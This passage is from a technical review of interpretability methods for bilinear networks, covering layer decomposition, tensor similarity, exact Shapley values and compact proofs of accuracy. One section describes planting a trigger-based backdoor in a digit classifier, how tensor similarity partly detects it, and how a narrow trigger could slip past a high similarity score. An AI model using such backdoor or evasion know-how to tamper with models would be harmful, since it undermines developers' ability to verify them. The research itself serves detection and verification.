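| Input to the unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

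None of the layers looked simple on its own. Dooms and colleagues saw the structure only when they considered how later layers used each direction.

The low values for the first two layers are partly due to the constant input. Interactions with the constant account for about 90% of the size of these layers' tensors, and multiplying by a constant is linear. These layers therefore mostly add up patterns such as edges and parts of digits, and the third layer multiplies the results. Because of this, the researchers could trace the top eigenvector for each digit in the last layer back to the pixels almost linearly. The resulting images look like typical digits.

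It also makes the experiment a weak test of depth. The model could have computed a polynomial of degree 8, but in practice it is close to some linear processing followed by a single quadratic layer. Adding two layers raised accuracy only from 83.8% to 85.4%. Layers that relied heavily on one another's products would be harder to interpret, and Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may have such layers.

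Even a single prediction could be complicated. For a picture of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect supported 9. The model still answered 3, because many features with small negative effects together suppressed the 9. This resembles the long list of small effects that Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe, though the task here is much simpler.

The abstract says that χ-nets are as accurate as their conventional counterparts, but the appendix shows they were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. A linear model reached only 23% accuracy, so the χ-nets kept most of the benefit of nonlinearity.

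### From image models to language models

ODT's running time grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of layers, but with the fourth power of the width. Memory is the tighter limit, because the algorithm has to store a full tensor for a layer, whose number of entries is roughly the cube of the width. That is about 450 million entries at GPT-2 Small's width of 768, and 69 billion at a width of 4,096.

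Its ranking also depends only on the size of coefficients, not on which inputs occur in practice. A direction could rank highly because of large coefficients for pixels or words that never appear together. Dooms and colleagues plan to include the dataset in the decomposition, which would make the ranking more relevant but also more dependent on the data.

Attention adds another complication because it combines information from different positions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a similar layer-by-layer calculation to compare versions of a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, trained on The Pile. This shows that the calculation works with attention in a small language model, but comparing two models doesn't require explaining what either one does.

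### Toy languages with known rules

Nobody knows the full set of rules that a model should learn from ordinary text, so the researcher who ran the 500-million-parameter experiments has begun to train small transformers on an artificial language. The plan, set out in a 2026 research proposal, is to build the language from patterns that researchers have already found in real models, then test whether they can recover those patterns from the weights.

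The first example is a two-layer model with bilinear attention and no MLPs. Some rules in its language depend only on the current word. After "alice", the next word is "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Other rules also depend on an earlier word. For example, "big" is followed by "at" if "beach" came shortly before it, and "small" is followed by "to" if "office" did.

Multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices shows the first kind of rule directly. The second kind appears in the matrices that compute attention scores, which have four large entries, one for each of the language's four rules of this kind. Two of these entries are negative, which would be puzzling in a softmax model. In this model, a negative attention value multiplies a negative output, so their product still raises the probability of the right word.

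The example is a useful check, but an easy one, because the researcher knew which four rules to look for. It also has few of the overlapping heuristics that made "is" and "was" hard to explain. The proposal is to add nested brackets, longer-range dependencies and other patterns, and to make the models larger. Researchers could then gradually increase the number of interacting rules and find the point at which reading the weights no longer works.

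## Checking that an explanation matches the network

If a network was trained on an artificial language, a researcher can compare an explanation of it with the rules that generated the text. For most networks, no such rules are available, so the researcher has to compare the explanation with the network itself.

This check has to catch explanations that fit the sampled inputs but fail on others. Such an explanation can arise by accident, as with Olah's transcoder, which memorised an answer instead of computing it. An attacker can also cause the problem deliberately by planting a backdoor, which means training the network to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. An explanation that leaves out the backdoor will pass every test whose inputs lack the trigger.

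### Comparing outputs, weights and functions

A researcher can compare two networks by their outputs on a dataset, by their weight matrices, or by the functions that their weights define. Three small bilinear networks show how much the results can differ:

- A computes $x_1 \cdot x_1 - x_2 \cdot x_2$
- B computes $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$
- C computes $x_1 \cdot x_1 + x_2 \cdot x_2$

A and B compute the same function with different weights. C has the same weights as A except for one sign. All three have two hidden units, although B sets the weights of one unit to zero. Suppose $x_2$ is zero for every input in the dataset. The table gives each network's cosine similarity to A.

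| Network | Outputs on the dataset | Weight matrices | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

The outputs can't distinguish B from C, because the dataset never tests the second input. Comparing the weights gives the wrong ranking, with C closer to A than B is.

The last column is tensor similarity, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in 2026. For networks with one bilinear layer and one output, it is the cosine similarity of their interaction matrices:

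$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\langle Q_A, Q_B \rangle}{\lVert Q_A \rVert\, \lVert Q_B \rVert}$$

Here $\langle Q_A, Q_B \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\lVert Q \rVert$ is the square root of $\langle Q, Q \rangle$. The matrices must be symmetric. Before symmetrisation, the matrices for A and B are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

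and their similarity is only 0.71. Symmetrisation averages the −1 and 1 off the diagonal of B's matrix to zero, which makes it identical to A's.

With several outputs, the sums run over all the interaction matrices. For a single layer, a score of 1 means the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. A network whose logits are all twice another's therefore counts as identical to it, although its predictions are more confident.

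The score can also measure how much of a layer an explanation covers. If the explanation keeps only some of the eigenvectors of $Q$, its similarity to the full layer is the square root of its share of the sum of squared eigenvalues. For example, with eigenvalues of 3, −2 and 1, keeping the first two gives $\sqrt{13/14}$, or about 0.96.

### Agreement on random inputs

A similar calculation predicts how well two networks' outputs agree on random inputs. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the average product of two quadratic outputs is

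$$\mathbb{E}[f_A(x) f_B(x)] = 2\langle Q_A, Q_B \rangle + \text{tr}(Q_A)\,\text{tr}(Q_B)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For A and B this gives $2 \times 2 + 0 = 4$, the same as averaging $(x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2$ directly. Dividing by the corresponding values for each network with itself turns the average into a score between −1 and 1. The weights thus give the expected agreement over all Gaussian inputs without any sampling.

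The trace term can change the similarity score. The interaction matrices of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have no nonzero entries in common, so their cosine is 0. But the Gaussian score is 1/3, because neither function is ever negative and their outputs therefore partly agree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe tensor similarity as the Gaussian version, but their published layer-by-layer algorithm leaves out the trace term.

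That algorithm compares deep networks without building their full tensors. It starts with the identity matrix as $G$ and updates it at each layer:

$$G_{\text{new}} = D_A\big[(L_A G L_B^T) \odot (R_A G R_B^T) + (L_A G R_B^T) \odot (R_A G L_B^T)\big] D_B^T$$

Each entry of $G$ compares one output of A's layers so far with one output of B's. The two products inside the brackets account for symmetrisation by covering both ways of matching $L$ and $R$. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries is the numerator of the score. Running the same calculation on A with itself and on B with itself gives the two norms.

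In the example above, all three runs give 4, so the score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 1$. Each value is twice the one in the earlier formula, but the factor of 2 cancels. For layers with 2,048 hidden units, the largest matrix has about 4.2 million entries, however many layers there are.

This shortcut can give a low score to two networks that compute the same function, because it symmetrises each layer separately. Symmetrising the whole network would require the full tensor. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ and multiplies those. Both output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but their first layers have no products in common, so every entry of $G$ is zero after one step and the final score is 0. In a deep network, a score of 1 still guarantees the same function up to a positive factor, but a low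 score doesn't prove that the functions differ.

### Tracking a network through training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used tensor similarity to compare checkpoints saved during training. One experiment used a network with a single bilinear layer that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). They trained it on the digits 0 to 4 and then added the others one at a time. After a control stage with all ten digits, they removed the 9s so that the network would forget them, and later put them back.

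For the output that scores the digit 9, tensor similarity split the checkpoints into two groups, depending on whether the current training images included 9s. The similarity between checkpoints from different groups was close to zero. Comparisons of outputs and of weight matrices showed a much weaker pattern.

They also trained a second network from a different random starting point on different images, and calculated how its tensor changed when it learned the digit 9 by subtracting the earlier tensor from the later one. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when it forgot the 9s and recovered when it relearned them. This is a harder test than comparing checkpoints from one run, because there is no reason to expect the hidden units of separately trained networks to match.

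Another single-layer network learned to add numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy rose at once on the training pairs and later jumped from chance to perfect on held-out pairs. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept changing after the jump, until the frequencies it used settled near the end of training. The falling loss over the same period also showed that learning had not finished.

The largest test used a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention and no MLPs, trained on about 4 billion tokens from The Pile. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity divided training into distinct phases with sharp transitions, while the existing measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. How well the model predicted common word sequences also changed through most of training, which is consistent with several phases. But the true phases are unknown, so this experiment can't show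 that tensor similarity found the right ones.

### Detecting a planted backdoor

For the backdoor experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the house-number images again. They stamped a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9s. The trained network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9s. Its accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so ordinary tests did not reveal the attack.

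The split measures how clearly each method separated the checkpoints before the attack from those after it. It is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

| What the method compares | Split |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensors, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensors, the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
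| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needed no images, and its larger score for the digit 9 indicated the affected class.

The numbers are hard to compare across rows, because methods with more variable scores tend to show larger splits. The experiment also doesn't measure how large a split harmless retraining would cause. In the forgetting experiment, adding and removing ordinary 9s changed the same part of the tensor. A developer can therefore use a large change in the score for 9 to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anyone tampered with the model.

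Tensor similarity also requires a reference model, so it can't find a backdoor in a single model by itself. A developer who keeps checkpoints can compare a model with its earlier versions, but someone who downloads a finished model has nothing to compare it with.

### What a similarity score can miss

Two networks with a high similarity score can still differ greatly on particular inputs. Suppose $Q_A$ has a squared size of 100, and network B adds $(v \cdot x)^2$ to A's output, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 that has no effect on A's output. The similarity is $100/\sqrt{100 \times 101}$, or 0.995, but on the input $10v$, A outputs 0 and B outputs 100. A backdoor with a narrow trigger could take this form.

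Low scores can also be misleading, because real inputs aren't Gaussian. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers drawn from nine different distributions, and checked whether tensor similarity predicted how closely the networks' outputs agreed on those inputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, because many weights then had little effect on the answer but still counted towards the score.

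That exception may be the most relevant case for real networks. Images often have pixels that barely vary, and activations in language models vary far more in some directions than in others. The good results are also weak evidence about trained networks, since the networks were right only about half the time or less on six of the nine distributions. Those distributions were mostly symmetric about zero, and a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$.

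The method works only for multilinear models, which excludes nearly all the language models in use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present it partly as a way to verify explanations, but their experiments compare networks with one another or with differences between networks. None tests a proposed explanation against the network it describes.

### Exact attributions

Many explanations are attributions, which divide a network's output among its inputs. Researchers could check estimated attributions against exact ones if they had them. A common standard is the Shapley value, which averages how much an input adds to the output over every order in which the inputs could be introduced.

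Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use an equivalent formula based on interactions. With $I(S)$ for the interaction among a set of inputs $S$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

Each interaction is split equally among the inputs involved. In the earlier three-input ReLU neuron, every pair had an interaction of 1 and the triple had −1. Each input therefore gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and the three values add up to the neuron's output of 2. Removing the inputs one at a time had suggested that each contributed 1.

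A quadratic has no interactions above pairs. If absent inputs count as zero, the formula for $x^T Q x$ reduces to

$$\Phi_i = x_i\,(Qx)_i$$

so one multiplication by $Q$ gives the Shapley values of all the inputs. The half rule for gated products gives the same answer for a bilinear layer.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Shapley values are NP-hard or harder to compute for several kinds of network with ReLU or sigmoid activations. No known algorithm can compute them for these networks without taking exponential time in the worst case. This is true even in the simplest version, where fixed values replace the missing inputs. However, the values may be much easier to approximate for a trained network with few strong interactions.

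*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that the answer for tensor networks depends on their shape. It also studies binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1.

| Model | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Tensor trains (tensors joined in a chain) | Polynomial time |
| Decision trees, linear models, linear recurrent networks | Polynomial time |
| Binarised networks of fixed width | Polynomial time |
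| Binarised networks of fixed depth | NP-hard |
| Tensor networks of any shape | #P-hard, which is probably harder still |
| A single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs | Intractable |

Stacked bilinear layers form a tree, and Marzouk and colleagues leave trees to future work. Heidari and colleagues do handle balanced binary trees. They switch input $i$ on and off while scaling all the other inputs by a number $t$. The difference in output is a polynomial in $t$, and with $n$ inputs, $2n$ evaluations are enough to find its coefficients. The coefficient of $t^s$ is the total of the interactions between $i$ and $s$ other inputs, so dividing it by $s + 1$ and adding up the results gives the Shapley value. (The printed pseudocode uses different weights and leaves out a correction that they require. For the function $x_1$ with two inputs, it would give the first input 0.5 instead of 1.)

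The method doesn't carry over directly because each input appears at only one leaf in their trees, whereas a stack of bilinear layers repeats the whole input at every leaf. Adding up the interactions one by one is also impractical, since even two layers can have billions of them.

For a network that isn't multilinear, Heidari and colleagues fit a tensor-network surrogate and compute the surrogate's Shapley values exactly. If the surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every combination of present and absent inputs, these Shapley values differ from the network's by at most $2\varepsilon$. But $n$ inputs have $2^n$ combinations, so checking that condition directly means evaluating the network on all of them, which is the problem the surrogate was meant to avoid.

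Even exact attributions don't identify the function. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a Shapley value of 0.5 for both $x_1x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Comparing attributions can therefore show that an explanation is wrong, but can't confirm that it is right.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A program computes the bound from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the result is valid for any weights. A bad explanation gives a weak but still valid bound, because the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

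In one study, 151 small transformers learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it attends to.

Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. One shorter proof relies on attention averaging over positions. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. An even shorter proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

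| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Grouping the smaller numbers loses much more. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general test of explanations, in which a tight bound indicates accuracy and a short proof indicates simplicity.

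Small errors can ruin a proof when they pass through several steps. The attention scores in these models come from a product of four matrices, which has a very simple approximation with little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the bound useless.

### What nonlinear layers cost a proof

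Activation functions make short proofs harder because they prevent a researcher from merging layers. In an example from Yip and colleagues, ten 512 × 512 matrices in a row multiply into one matrix with about 262,000 entries, but with a ReLU between each pair, all 2.6 million original entries may matter.

Yip and colleagues' integral for modular addition gives a short proof for a ReLU layer. They split ReLU into $x/2$, which is linear, and $|x|/2$. For the second part, each neuron supplies one rectangle under a curve whose slope never exceeds 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error for every input at once. The proved limits on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency. These were more than ten times the actual errors, which were between 0.03 and 0.05, even though the layer's formula was known. The proof is loose because neighbouring rectangles' errors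 partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no quick way to account for that.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts a more automatic proof, using a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs activations at many layers from one set of features. The proof carries an error limit $\varepsilon$ from each layer to the next:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = K\varepsilon + (\text{error in predicting this layer's features from the last})$$

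The layer can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a factor of $K$. If $K$ were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590, even if the layers added no errors of their own.

Part of the error added at an MLP comes from features that interact in the same neuron. The proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature and counts the other features' contributions as error. In a small model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Penalising the other contributions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bounds are useful for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

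A bilinear layer would avoid the error from interactions, because a proof could calculate the interactions exactly from the weights. Earlier errors could still grow. The slope of a quadratic increases with the size of its input, so $K$ is finite only if the input is bounded.
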